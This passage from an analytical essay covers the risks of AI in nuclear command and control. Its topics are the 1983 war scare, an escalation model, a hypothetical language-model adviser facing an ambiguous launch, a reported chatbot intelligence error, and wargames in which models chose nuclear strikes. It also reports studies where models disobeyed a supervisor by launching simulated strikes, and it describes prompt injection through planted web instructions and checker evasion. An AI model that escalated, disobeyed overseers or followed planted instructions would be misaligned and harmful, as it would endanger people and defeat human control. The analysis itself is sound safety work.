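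Miles denies that Soviet leaders ever considered this possibility or a pre-emptive attack of their own. He traces most of the near-war story to Gordievsky, who described an urgent KGB telegram that nobody has found in the archives. East German officers knew the script for Able Archer in advance, and a spy inside NATO reported no preparations for war. The Politburo held an emergency meeting after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that September, but its first meeting after the exercise dealt only with domestic business. Officers at some missile bases did go on higher alert, but their commanders told them it was because of a national holiday on 7 November.

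Miles also points out that the Warsaw Pact's alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. Leaders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then. The argument is good, but it depends on exact dates, and the board dates the end of the flight suspension a day later. The exercise's dates have also caused confusion. *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, used a US Air Force report to correct another historian who had dated its start to 2 November.

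Both sides' evidence has gaps. Much of the KGB's archive remains closed, and former Soviet officials had reason to present themselves as calm and well informed. The board had better information about Soviet aircraft than about Soviet intentions, and admitted that the depth of the concern was hard to judge. The documents support a general fear of war and a limited military reaction, but do not show that anyone was close to ordering a nuclear strike.

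A rival loop can form whenever one side's precautions prompt the other's, even without a near-war. Miles accepts that the Soviet alerts partly reflected awareness of NATO's exercises and a wish to show readiness. The loop went no further because Perroots did not respond in kind.

### A model of two alert levels

A simple model shows why the strength of each side's response matters. Let *a* and *b* be the alert levels of two states, A and B. Each would stay at level 1 if it ignored the other, and each adds a multiple of the other's level:

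a = 1 + j × b

b = 1 + k × a

If both multiples are 0.8 and B starts at level 1, A moves to 1.8. B responds by moving to 2.44, A moves to 2.95, and B to 3.36. The increases keep shrinking, and both states end up at 5. Solving the two equations together gives the final levels for any multiples whose product is below 1:

a = (1 + j) ÷ (1 − j × k)

b = (1 + k) ÷ (1 − j × k)

Suppose A installs software that detects more of B's activity and recommends precautions sooner, which raises A's multiple to 1.2. In the table, an exchange is one response by each state.

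| A's multiple | B's multiple | Product | A settles at | B settles at | Exchanges before B is at least halfway there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 55 | 45 | 17 |
| 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.00 | Does not settle | Does not settle | – |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |

A's multiple rises by half, but its final alert level rises elevenfold. B's level rises ninefold, even though B has not changed its own system. If the product reaches 1, the levels rise without limit. The bottom row resembles Perroots's decision, since one side can stop the escalation by refusing to respond.

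The final levels are hard to predict from the early steps. After two exchanges, A is at about 3 in the first case and 4.3 in the second, but the final levels are 5 and 55.

The time each exchange takes doesn't affect the final levels, but it determines how long people have to notice the pattern and stop it. The 17 exchanges in the second row take more than two weeks at one day each, but less than three hours at ten minutes each.

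The model leaves out a great deal. Real alert levels have a maximum and tend to rise in steps. Crews get tired, and forces cannot stay at high readiness indefinitely. Governments can telephone each other, misread what they see or decide to wait, and more than two may be involved. Nobody has measured the multiples for any real pair of states, and they would probably change during a crisis, so a level of 55 is not a forecast. The model is useful for showing that when two sides already respond strongly to each other, a modest change in one side's system can have a very large effect.

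Automation can also lower a multiple. Software that reliably recognised routine exercises would give commanders less reason to respond to them. The four-stage model cannot distinguish automation that lowers the multiple from automation that raises it, because its ratings do not include responsiveness or delay. Two warning centres could both heavily automate their analysis and leave every decision to people, yet have multiples of 0.8 and 1.2.

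The model's inventors acknowledged that its stages overlap and that perception and action can form a repeating cycle. But they were describing a single worker, who can usually see what his or her actions produce. The NATO exercise affected NATO's later warnings only through the decisions of Soviet officers whom NATO could not observe.

Feedback also undermines one of the model's main safeguards, the test of reliability. Suppose a machine wrongly warns that an enemy is preparing for war. The state goes on alert, and the enemy sees this and begins to prepare. Anybody who checks a few days later will find enemy preparations and may count the warning as correct.

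### Changing the level of automation as conditions change

A more substantial reply is *adaptive automation*, in which the level of automation changes during operation. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) applied the idea to soldiers who supervise uncrewed vehicles. The paper builds on the four-stage model, which Parasuraman had helped to invent.

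The paper lists several triggers for a change in the level of automation. A critical event, such as an incoming attack, might switch on an aircraft's defences. The system might also monitor the operator's performance, measure physical signs such as heart rate, or use a model that predicts when the operator will struggle. Designers can combine these methods.

One experiment tested whether a person's performance could be used to trigger automation. Participants identified targets seen by a drone, rerouted a ground vehicle around obstacles, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In the adaptive version, software took over target identification only if a participant had noticed fewer than half of the map changes. Participants in this version went on to notice more changes than those who received the same help regardless of performance, and both groups did better than people with no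 help. Both kinds of automation also reduced workload.

This shows that feedback can be useful when designers build it in deliberately and measure its effects. But the experiment's loop ran between one person and one machine, and the software was designed to keep that person alert and not overloaded. Two states in a feedback loop have no shared aim, and neither controls the whole loop.

Adaptive automation could strengthen a feedback loop between rivals. If signs of an enemy attack trigger more automation, the system will respond faster and perhaps more forcefully as tension rises. A designer could instead require more human checks when both sides are on alert, but those checks would take time in an emergency. Either way, the designer would have to consider the enemy's likely reaction, which is not among the paper's triggers for changing the level of automation.

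Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also acknowledged that adaptive systems can confuse operators by changing unpredictably, and that measures of performance can take from tens of seconds to many minutes. That is a long time in a ten-minute launch decision. They recommended that early systems leave decision authority with the operator, either by asking permission before automation takes over or by announcing that it will take over unless the operator objects. These options closely resemble levels 5 and 6 on the ten-level scale, so even a paper by one of the model's inventors treats the two levels as equally protective of human authority.

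### Is "loop" the right word?

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that "loops of any kind" are a poor metaphor for decision systems. It traces the phrase "human in the loop" to remotely controlled machines, where sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back. A person can join that circuit and see the effect of each instruction. The paper argues that decision systems have no such return path, because information comes from many places and the outcome does not routinely go back to them. It adds that vague talk of a human in the loop can make a system sound safer than it is.

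The criticism applies well to official promises about nuclear weapons. A president who approves a launch cannot observe the result and then correct the order, so "in the loop" means little more than that the president took part. Wilson and colleagues also distinguish being kept informed from being in control, a difference the phrase hides.

Their argument goes too far if it rules out feedback in general. NATO's exercise affected Soviet behaviour, which reached NATO as new information. But nobody designed or controlled this return path, so the comparison with a remotely operated machine would be misleading here too. A reasonable test for calling something feedback is whether somebody can trace how an output changes a later input. If nobody can, "loop" is only a figure of speech.

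The same test shows that promising to keep a human in the loop means little without specifying which loop. In November 1983 the president still had authority over a launch, but the person in a position to interrupt the exchange of alerts was Perroots, an intelligence officer with no role in authorising a launch.

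## How does a language model that analyses and recommends cross the stage boundaries?

In 1983 some officers collected intelligence, others assessed it, and Perroots decided how to respond. In an *integrated language-model system*, one language model, or several sharing a context, collects intelligence, assesses it and proposes actions. A language model is a program that learns patterns from huge amounts of text and uses them to answer questions and write documents. Its *context* is the text it works from at a given moment, including its instructions, the documents it has retrieved and its own earlier output.

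One language model produces the search, the assessment and the list of options from a single context, so each can influence the others. A designer can still sort these outputs into the four stages because they differ in form.

### An ambiguous launch

During a tense week, a satellite detects a heat source rising from a rival state's coastal test range. It could be an attack, an unannounced missile test or a satellite launch. No radar can detect the object yet. The report reaches a regional command, which has ten minutes to brief a senior conference.

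In this hypothetical case, the duty officer passes the report to a language-model system that can search databases and public sources, query sensors and send messages to other commands. It writes a one-page assessment and ranks three options:

- *Wait* for radar data, and ask the rival government what it launched.
- *Disperse* aircraft and mobile command posts away from their bases.
- *Prepare to strike* by drawing up a retaliatory attack for the national leader to approve or reject.

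Under the four-stage model, the system would have a high level of automation in information acquisition and analysis, and a low level in decision selection. Narrowing the options to three is level 3 on the ten-level scale, although putting one of them first comes close to level 4. People make the choice and carry it out. This is roughly the profile that Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for high-risk work.

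### The first reading guides the search

Suppose the system first interprets the satellite report as a possible attack. It then searches for signs of mobilisation, finds some and searches for more. If it had first interpreted the report as a possible test, it would have looked for shipping warnings near the test range and earlier launches from the same site.

Suppose also that the databases hold ten relevant documents about mobilisation and ten about tests, and that the system retrieves five. If it picked them at random, the chance that all five were about mobilisation would be under 2%. If it searches for "mobilisation", all five will almost certainly be about mobilisation. This collection loop resembles the one in the KGB's RYaN programme, but it runs inside one machine and takes seconds.

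Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examine this problem in *agents*, systems in which a model uses tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps. They argue that an agent takes part in the decision when it chooses which sources to query, because that choice determines what information commanders have. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a naval task group's picture of the surrounding sea. The agent also identifies gaps in the picture and selects the ships and aircraft that could fill them, so the picture's completeness depends partly on the system being tested.

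Human analysts follow hunches too, and software can at least keep a full log of its searches. But the duty officer would have little time to read the log, which would not show the searches the system never ran.

A search can also retrieve instructions. Richard and colleagues cite research on indirect prompt injection, in which a language model follows commands that somebody has hidden in a document it retrieves. A third country that wanted to provoke a crisis could plant instructions on a public website for such systems to disregard test notices. Checking the document's format would not reveal the planted instructions.

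### The summary favours an option

The assessment has to fit on one page, so the system leaves most of the material out. It also has to express doubt in words. Consider two possible opening sentences:

- "One satellite reports a launch, and no radar has confirmed it."
- "A satellite has detected a launch, and an attack cannot be ruled out."

Both are accurate, but the first makes waiting seem sensible and the second makes it seem negligent. Psychologists call this a framing effect. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. The safer programme was chosen by 72% of those told that it would save 200 people, but by only 22% of those told that 400 would die, which is the same outcome.

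Military decision-support software already combines analysis and recommendation. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) describe systems that build a picture of the situation from raw intelligence, then generate and rank courses of action. They warn that framing effects may weaken users' judgement.

In the four-stage model, value judgements distinguish decision selection from analysis, but writing a one-page summary also requires them. The writer has to decide whether omitting a sign of attack would be worse than omitting a sign of a test. Human staff make the same judgement, but the intelligence officer who writes the summary and the planner who ranks the options are often different people and can challenge each other. If one system does both in a single document, the summary may read like an argument for the option it ranks first.

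### Earlier advice stays in the context

Three minutes after the report arrives, the system ranks *disperse* first. At minute six, a distant radar reports no detection, which could mean that there is no missile or that the missile is still below the radar's horizon. The officer asks for an update, and the system produces one from a context that includes its own earlier recommendation. The update may well explain why the radar result is compatible with an attack, because that explanation fits the recommendation.

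Richard and colleagues describe a planning system that keeps its history between sessions, so the options it generated earlier influence later ones. In their naval scenario, an officer coming on watch cannot tell which parts of the system's picture were observed and which were inferred from earlier observations, and so may mistake a guess for a fact. They also cite research suggesting that an error can seem more credible each time an agent passes it on. Whether the error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself.

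This mechanism can also make results hard to reproduce. Each step depends on the previous one, so a small early difference can lead to a different plan. Two staffs could give the same system the same problem and get different options, even if neither made a mistake.

The evidence for these effects in command systems is indirect. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and interviewed about a dozen experts, but they did no experiments. They mostly inferred the problems from how agents work and what existing tests assume. They also cite tests in which agents lost track of important information during long tasks, so the system may instead fail in the opposite way and forget the radar result altogether.

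### Searches and messages are actions

While gathering information, the system asks for a radar to be turned towards the test range, which leaves another part of the sky less well covered. It also asks an allied command whether it has seen a launch. The allied duty officer, who has standing orders to alert bomber crews at any sign of attack, treats the question as a sign of attack.

Forces are already moving before the conference has met. In June 1980, a conference called to end a false alarm similarly caused Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off. The rival may also notice the ally's alert, which could start the kind of feedback between states that arose in 1983.

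Under the four-stage model, action implementation would still count as manual here, since people carry out the option that the conference selects. But the system handles its own queries and messages at level 7 or higher, acting first and informing the officer afterwards, if at all. Richard and colleagues make a similar point about software that reassigns military units, which in practice has whatever authority its tools give it, whether or not a commander explicitly granted it.

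A designer could prohibit certain messages, but Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on what advanced agents must not do will be much harder than directing them towards particular tasks.

### Stages inside stages

*A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) offers a way to describe what these mechanisms have in common. It treats people and machines as control loops with three functions. The *input function* builds a picture of the situation, the *reference function* supplies the goal to compare it with, and the *output function* acts to reduce the difference. Each function can contain smaller loops. For example, a language-model writing assistant may search the web as part of its input function, and it needs a way to determine when it has searched enough.

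In the ambiguous-launch case, the information acquisition stage contains all four stages on a smaller scale. The system reads the first results, assesses them, selects another query and sends it. Assigning a single level of automation to the whole stage hides the decisions made within it.

Schrills and Franke also argue that AI extends the long-standing questions of automation research, such as which functions to automate and how far, without invalidating earlier work. They present their own model as a framework for designers that still needs testing. They suggest, among other things, checking whether the person and the machine are pursuing compatible goals. The duty officer may want above all to avoid a false alarm, while the system's instructions may stress not missing an attack. Both could process the same satellite report competently and still favour different assessments.

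### One witness or two

The officials at the conference read that an attack is likely and that the system recommends dispersing the aircraft. They may be tempted to count these as two separate reasons to believe an attack is under way.

Suppose the odds of an attack are even before any report arrives. A 90%-reliable report says "attack" in 90% of real attacks and in 10% of false alarms. Each independent report that says "attack" therefore multiplies the odds by nine:

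0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9

Two independent reports that agree raise the odds that the alarm is real to 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, which leaves about a 1 in 82 chance of a false alarm. One report stated twice raises the odds only to 9 to 1, which leaves about a 1 in 10 chance, because the repetition adds no evidence.

A 50% chance of an attack would be a very high estimate for a single satellite report, since false alarms have been far more common than attacks. The table also includes a case in which an attack is initially unlikely.

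| Odds of an attack beforehand | After two independent reports | After one report stated twice |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 81 to 1 (98.8%) | 9 to 1 (90%) |
| 1 to 1,000 | 81 to 1,000 (7.5%) | 9 to 1,000 (0.9%) |

A recommendation can say even less about the likelihood of an attack than an assessment does. Suppose dispersing the aircraft costs 1 unit and would save 20 units if the attack were real. Dispersing them is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 5%:

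1 ÷ 20 = 0.05

A well-designed system would recommend dispersal even if it estimated a 90% chance of a false alarm. Officials who took the recommendation as confirmation of an attack would badly misread it. The four-stage model is helpful here because its distinction between analysis and decision selection explains the mistake.

### Influence from outside the nuclear system

In the ambiguous-launch case, the language model is inside the command that handles the warning. Shanahan worries more about a route that begins outside that command, when analysts use generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) for ordinary intelligence work. Their conclusions go into a broader assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning, and by then the document may no longer mention AI.

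Shanahan considers today's language models too brittle, skewed and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, but he regards some use of AI in systems adjacent to nuclear ones as "all but certain". The boundary between the two is already hard to draw, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems and many other networks feed or could feed into them. He wants governments to map these influences before a crisis, because there may be no time to trace them during one.

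His argument was mostly a forecast when he published it in September 2025. A reported incident in spring 2026 unfolded much as he had described, though it involved no nuclear forces. During the war with Iran, the US military made plans to intercept a Chinese ship that an intelligence report claimed was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to the CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

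Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises how CNN's sources explained the error. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard official report, a format commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the mistake.

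The account rests on four unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Many other outlets carried the story, but they relied on CNN, so their reports do not independently confirm it. The headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* refers to "nuclear arms" instead of components.

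If the account is accurate, people made every decision, and nothing in it suggests that the chatbot recommended boarding the ship. Under the four-stage model, the chatbot's use would count as help with analysis, plus some formatting. But the formatting mattered because it removed a visible sign that the finding needed checking.

Shanahan's proposal that analysts disclose their use of generative AI might have prompted an earlier check, but it would work less well once nearly every document carried such a disclosure. It would be more useful for analysts to disclose which claims came from the model and which sources it had searched. Common rules for checking would also help. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the services had no joint guidelines for catching them.

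### Military use in 2025 and 2026

Wood and colleagues urge people to name the particular system they are discussing, because a criticism of one kind of AI may not apply to another. For nuclear command, this means distinguishing between systems for conventional planning and intelligence, systems for missile warning, and NC3 itself.

Language models have spread fastest in conventional work. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to speed up military use of AI. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a memo announcing it promised AI models to three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels". TechRadar reports his department's claim that more than 1.3 million people had used its GenAI.mil service within five months. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists several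 supply deals, including a reported February agreement for the military to use the Grok model and a May partnership with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon.

The closest known counterpart to the hypothetical system is Agent Network, which the US Department of War launched in June 2026. Richard and colleagues describe it as a planned capability in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. Agent Network therefore combines the first three stages, but it is meant for conventional battle management. The department has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

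*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that missile warning systems use older, rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. Such software does not choose new sources or carry earlier advice into a later assessment, so most of the four mechanisms do not apply to it. NORAD also uses a tool called Pathfinder, which combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Pathfinder could become a shared source of error, but that problem differs from a language model recommending a response. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes existing warning systems as semi-automated and expects that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

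Mishra and Reiner describe the AI used across NC3 as narrow, with each tool doing a specific job such as predicting equipment failures or detecting anomalies. Planners have traditionally preferred software whose reasoning they can follow and verify. This may be changing. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI directly, but STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress referred to opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning).

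Weapons laboratories also use AI, but for design. In War on the Rocks' *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, the head of the agency that maintains US warheads describes a test vehicle its scientists developed with generative AI and 3D printing. He distinguishes this work from decisions to use nuclear weapons, which he says belong to the president alone.

None of these accounts describes a language model inside US missile warning or nuclear command. However, much about those systems is secret, and the accounts contain very little about other nuclear states.

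### Restoring the stages by design

The four mechanisms arise when designers let one model and one context handle everything. Designers can avoid them by separating the stages again, and the table compares three ways to do this.

| Mechanism | Separate models for assessing and ranking | Fixed interfaces and rules | Human assessment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading guides the search | Little help | Helps if the system must check a set list of sources | Helps if the officer sees unfiltered data |
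| Summary favours an option | Helps if the ranking model also sees the raw data | Helps in part | Gives the conference a second version |
| Earlier advice stays in the context | Helps if the assessing model never sees the ranking | Helps if the system starts each update afresh | Gives a baseline for comparison |
| Searches and messages are actions | Little help | Helps if rules block unapproved messages | Little help |

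If separate models did the work, one would assess the launch and another would rank the options. The main weakness is that the second model depends on what the first one writes. Richard and colleagues point out that engineers normally fix the connection between two components in advance, whereas language-model agents often communicate in free text that they generate as they run. In one of their scenarios, three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three are based on different positions for the same forces, and the contradiction appears only when the software combines them. Human staffs used to catch such problems by talking to each other.

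Designers would also have to show that separation improves the results. Richard and colleagues cite a review in which seven of ten recent methods for coordinating agents had effects smaller than the normal variation between runs. Using another model as a checker also has problems. In one study they cite, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised a checking model's false positive rate by up to 90%.

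Fixed interfaces would replace some of the free text with a form. For every launch report, the system might have to record which sensors detected the object, which should have detected it but did not, and what it found in test notices and space-launch schedules, so that any omission would be visible. A separate program could also block any message to another command until the officer approved it, which would restore level 5 for that action.

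Such rules control whether a message goes out more easily than whether its content is fair. Some of them also offer only statistical guarantees. Richard and colleagues describe "behavioural contracts" under which an agent must comply with at least a stated probability. If that probability were 99% for each action and the actions were independent, an agent that took 50 actions would have about a 40% chance of breaking the contract at least once:

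1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

In the third design, the duty officer writes a short estimate before seeing the system's assessment or options, so the estimate can serve as independent evidence. If the officer and the system are each 90% reliable, work independently and agree, the odds that they are right rise from even to 81 to 1. If they disagree, their reports cancel out and the odds remain even, so the conference can see that it doesn't yet know what happened.

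The estimate is independent only if the officer works from the satellite data and not from a screen the system has already filtered. Making the estimate also uses some of the ten minutes. Under pressure, officers might write something vague and then adopt the machine's answer. Studies of reliance on AI advice can show how often people do this. Commands should at least record how often officers reject the system's recommendations and why. Richard and colleagues warn that if people approve almost everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision.

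For a launch warning, the best design would combine a human estimate, a required list of sources, and a block on unapproved messages. Separate models would also help, but they are the weakest safeguard on their own.

### What separate models may still share

Two models can run on different computers with different contexts and still make the same mistake, because they learned from much of the same text. Buying them from different companies may not solve this. Using a government system would not solve it either, if the former senior official quoted in the Hindustan Times is right that internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

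The earlier calculation can show how much this matters. Suppose each model is still 90% reliable, but in a fraction *c* of cases the second model gives the same answer as the first, right or wrong, because of something they share. In the remaining cases it is independent. If both report an attack, the odds are:

9 × [c + 0.9(1 − c)] ÷ [c + 0.1(1 − c)]

| Share of cases in which the second model repeats the first | Odds of an attack when both report one |
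|---|---|
| 0 | 81 to 1 |
| 10% | 43 to 1 |
| 50% | 15.5 to 1 |
| 100% | 9 to 1 |

A dependence of only 10% nearly halves the odds. Testing the models one at a time would not reveal this dependence, just as testing the warning channels one at a time would not reveal their shared component.

Testing the two models together is possible but difficult. If each is wrong in 10% of cases, both would be wrong in 1% of cases if they were independent, and in 1.9% with 10% dependence. Testers would need roughly a thousand scenarios to distinguish these rates with reasonable confidence. They would have to write new ones, because the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 are so well known that the models have probably learned how they ended.

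Models from different companies would also share a gap in their training data. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another, so anything the models learn about the early minutes of one must come from exercises, theory, fiction or accounts of false alarms. Training on more text of this kind or adding a third model would not fill that gap.

In the ambiguous-launch case, radar is the better second source, and warning centres already pair it with satellites because it is independent of them. The officer would need to see the radar report directly, before the language model combines it with everything else.

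## What do experiments show about language models as crisis advisers?

In the ambiguous-launch case, two things have to go wrong before the language model causes a bad decision. It has to give bad advice, and the officials at the conference have to accept it:

P(bad decision through advice) = P(bad advice) × P(officials accept it, given that it is bad)

Suppose a model wrongly recommends escalation in 10% of ambiguous cases. If officials accept 8% of those recommendations, the model misleads them in 0.8% of ambiguous cases. If they accept 80%, the same model misleads them in 8% of cases.

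Different experiments are relevant to each factor. In some, language models play national leaders in simulated crises, with no human decision-maker. In others, people do a task, receive advice from a machine and can then change their answer. Only the second kind can directly show whether people still make a separate decision after getting a machine's advice.

### Language models as leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three leading language models play the heads of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while the other had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Nine games could run for up to 40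 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

On every turn, each model worked through the same steps:

- *Reflection*: it assessed the situation, its own judgement and the opponent's credibility.
- *Forecast*: it predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was.
- *Decision*: it chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both actions then took effect at the same time, so neither side could wait and react. The models picked their actions from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Once a model chose a nuclear option, an accident had a 5% to 15% chance of pushing its action one to three rungs higher.

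Reflection and forecast correspond to information analysis in the four-stage model, and the last step corresponds to decision selection. The steps are only weakly separated, because the same language model performed every step and received its earlier text word for word at each new one. Payne ran no games without the separate steps, so one cannot tell from the results whether separating them made the language models more careful.

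The steps show that a model's sound assessment does not reliably predict what it will choose. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately and still held back. When a deadline approached, it gave similar descriptions but used nuclear weapons. An officer who had learned to trust its analysis would not have known what it would recommend. This supports the four-stage model's distinction between analysis and decision selection, even when a single program does both.

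Even a well-argued forecast could mislead a conference that relied on it. In two deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of threatening stronger action than it took and predicted a milder move on the turn when GPT-5.2 made its most extreme choice.

### What the 95% counts

Payne's paper gives 95% (20 of the 21 games) as the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. Elsewhere it gives the same figure for games with "tactical nuclear use", meaning that a player reached rung 450 (a limited nuclear strike on a military target) or higher.

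| Level reached | Share of games | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher, by both sides | 95% | Anything from a public hint to all-out nuclear war |
| Rung 450 or higher | 95% | Limited and wider nuclear strikes, threats against cities, all-out nuclear war |
| Rung 850 or higher | 76% | Threats against cities, all-out nuclear war |

The count for rung 450 could include games in which neither side used a nuclear weapon. Rungs 850 and 950 are threats of a strategic attack, which a player can choose without firing anything, but a game with such a threat would still count as nuclear use. Payne reports three occasions on which a state made such a threat before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games and no strike followed in any of them, 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, would have included an actual strike.

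That is still a very high share, but it counts whole games rather than individual choices. Payne lists 28 choices at rung 450 or above, about 4% of roughly 650, but the list leaves out the final turn of each game, when some of the most extreme choices came. A model can therefore choose nuclear options rarely and still choose one in nearly every game, because a long game gives it many chances.

All-out nuclear war, rung 1,000, happened three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose rungs 725 and 950, and simulated accidents raised them to 1,000. The only game that stayed below rung 450 appears to be the one GPT-5.2 played against itself. It lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

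### How much the rules and prompts explain

A common objection to such games is that the designer's rules and prompts produce the result, and it has some force here. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the higher rung, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A player who made concessions would therefore usually lose territory automatically.

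Payne found it "somewhat alarming" that no model chose any of the eight conciliatory options. The mildest option the models chose, 45 times, was to send all forces back to where they had started. Payne suggests that training may have made concessions hard for the models, or that they predicted any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern is that the scoring gave concessions little chance of success.

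The briefings also encouraged nuclear use, so a model that attacked was partly following its instructions. In one scenario, both leaders were told that the enemy was about to launch, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the end of the regime, and the briefing acknowledged the nuclear taboo but added that "all options must be considered".

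But the prompts only partly explain the results, because models given the same briefing behaved very differently. In the scenario with an imminent enemy launch, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war by the fourth turn of one game. In another game of that scenario, Claude began by sending its forces back to their starting positions, reasoning that acting on flawed intelligence could start the war it was trying to prevent. In a scenario about keeping allies, GPT-5.2 and its copy never went past signalling, while Claude and Gemini went as far as threatening cities.

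In this last comparison, the outcome depended on the pair of models, so a government that tested only its own adviser would learn little about how a crisis might unfold when that adviser and a rival's respond to each other.

The most worrying result for nuclear command is that GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. It reached rung 450 in one of six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline, and its median highest rung rose from 175 to 900. Payne concedes that this does not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the deadline games also used different scenarios, including the two most alarming ones. A better test would run the same scenario with and without a deadline. Until somebody runs that test, a model's restraint in an exercise without a deadline is weak evidence about its advice in a ten-minute conference.

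Sensitivity to prompts makes any single rate of nuclear use hard to trust, but it doesn't justify dismissing the risk. Real military commands will write prompts too, and some of those prompts will stress the danger of waiting.

### Earlier games and newer models

The best-known earlier study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each run, one language model controlled eight fictional nations, which interacted for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, including trade talks, disarmament, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The team tested five models in three scenarios, with ten runs of each combination.

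To measure escalation, they sorted the actions into six grades of severity and scored an action of grade x as:

score = 2ˣ − 4

De-escalation (grade 1) scores −2, and a nuclear action (grade 6) scores 60. All five models escalated at the start, even in a scenario with no initial attack. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Scores also jumped sharply without an obvious warning.

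Nuclear actions were rare for most of the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never chose one, and they made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of all actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat. But about 7% of actions were nuclear for a version of GPT-4 that had not yet had the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm.

These rates are shares of actions, while Payne's 95% is a share of games, so the gap between them doesn't show that newer models are hundreds of times more dangerous. Payne's rate per choice, about 4%, is a closer comparison, but it includes threats. The starting positions also differed, with Rivera's nations able to trade and negotiate with seven others and Payne's already in a two-sided crisis.

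Neither experiment compared the models with human players. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) did so in *Human vs. Machine*, using a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. Language models and human experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether they were told to simulate a discussion among the players or simply state what a team would do. The simulated players barely engaged with each other, and the models could not reproduce how the human players' backgrounds affected their choices.

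That weakness matters for advice as well as for simulation, because a model that writes every participant's lines may produce what looks like a staff debate without the check that a real one provides.

Models also change within months, so these results are useful only for a limited time. Some evidence suggests that the basic problem persists in models newer than those of 2023. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. It reports that some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching simulated nuclear strikes, and that stronger reasoning did not remove the risk.

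The experiments' designs differ too much for these results to establish a trend. In Rivera's games, GPT-3.5 was among the most escalatory models and GPT-4 among the least, although OpenAI made both. A nuclear command could not assume that a new version of a model would behave like the old one or be safer.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Rivera and colleagues thought language models were more likely to advise people than to act alone. They feared that people might then carry out the models' proposals with little thought. Their games could not test this, because no person took part in the decisions.

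Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries and found a nonlinear relationship between knowledge of AI and trust in it. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were more prone to automation bias, and this bias levelled off among those with the most knowledge. This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make some users less careful than no training at all, though the experiment did not train anyone.

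A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), applied the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

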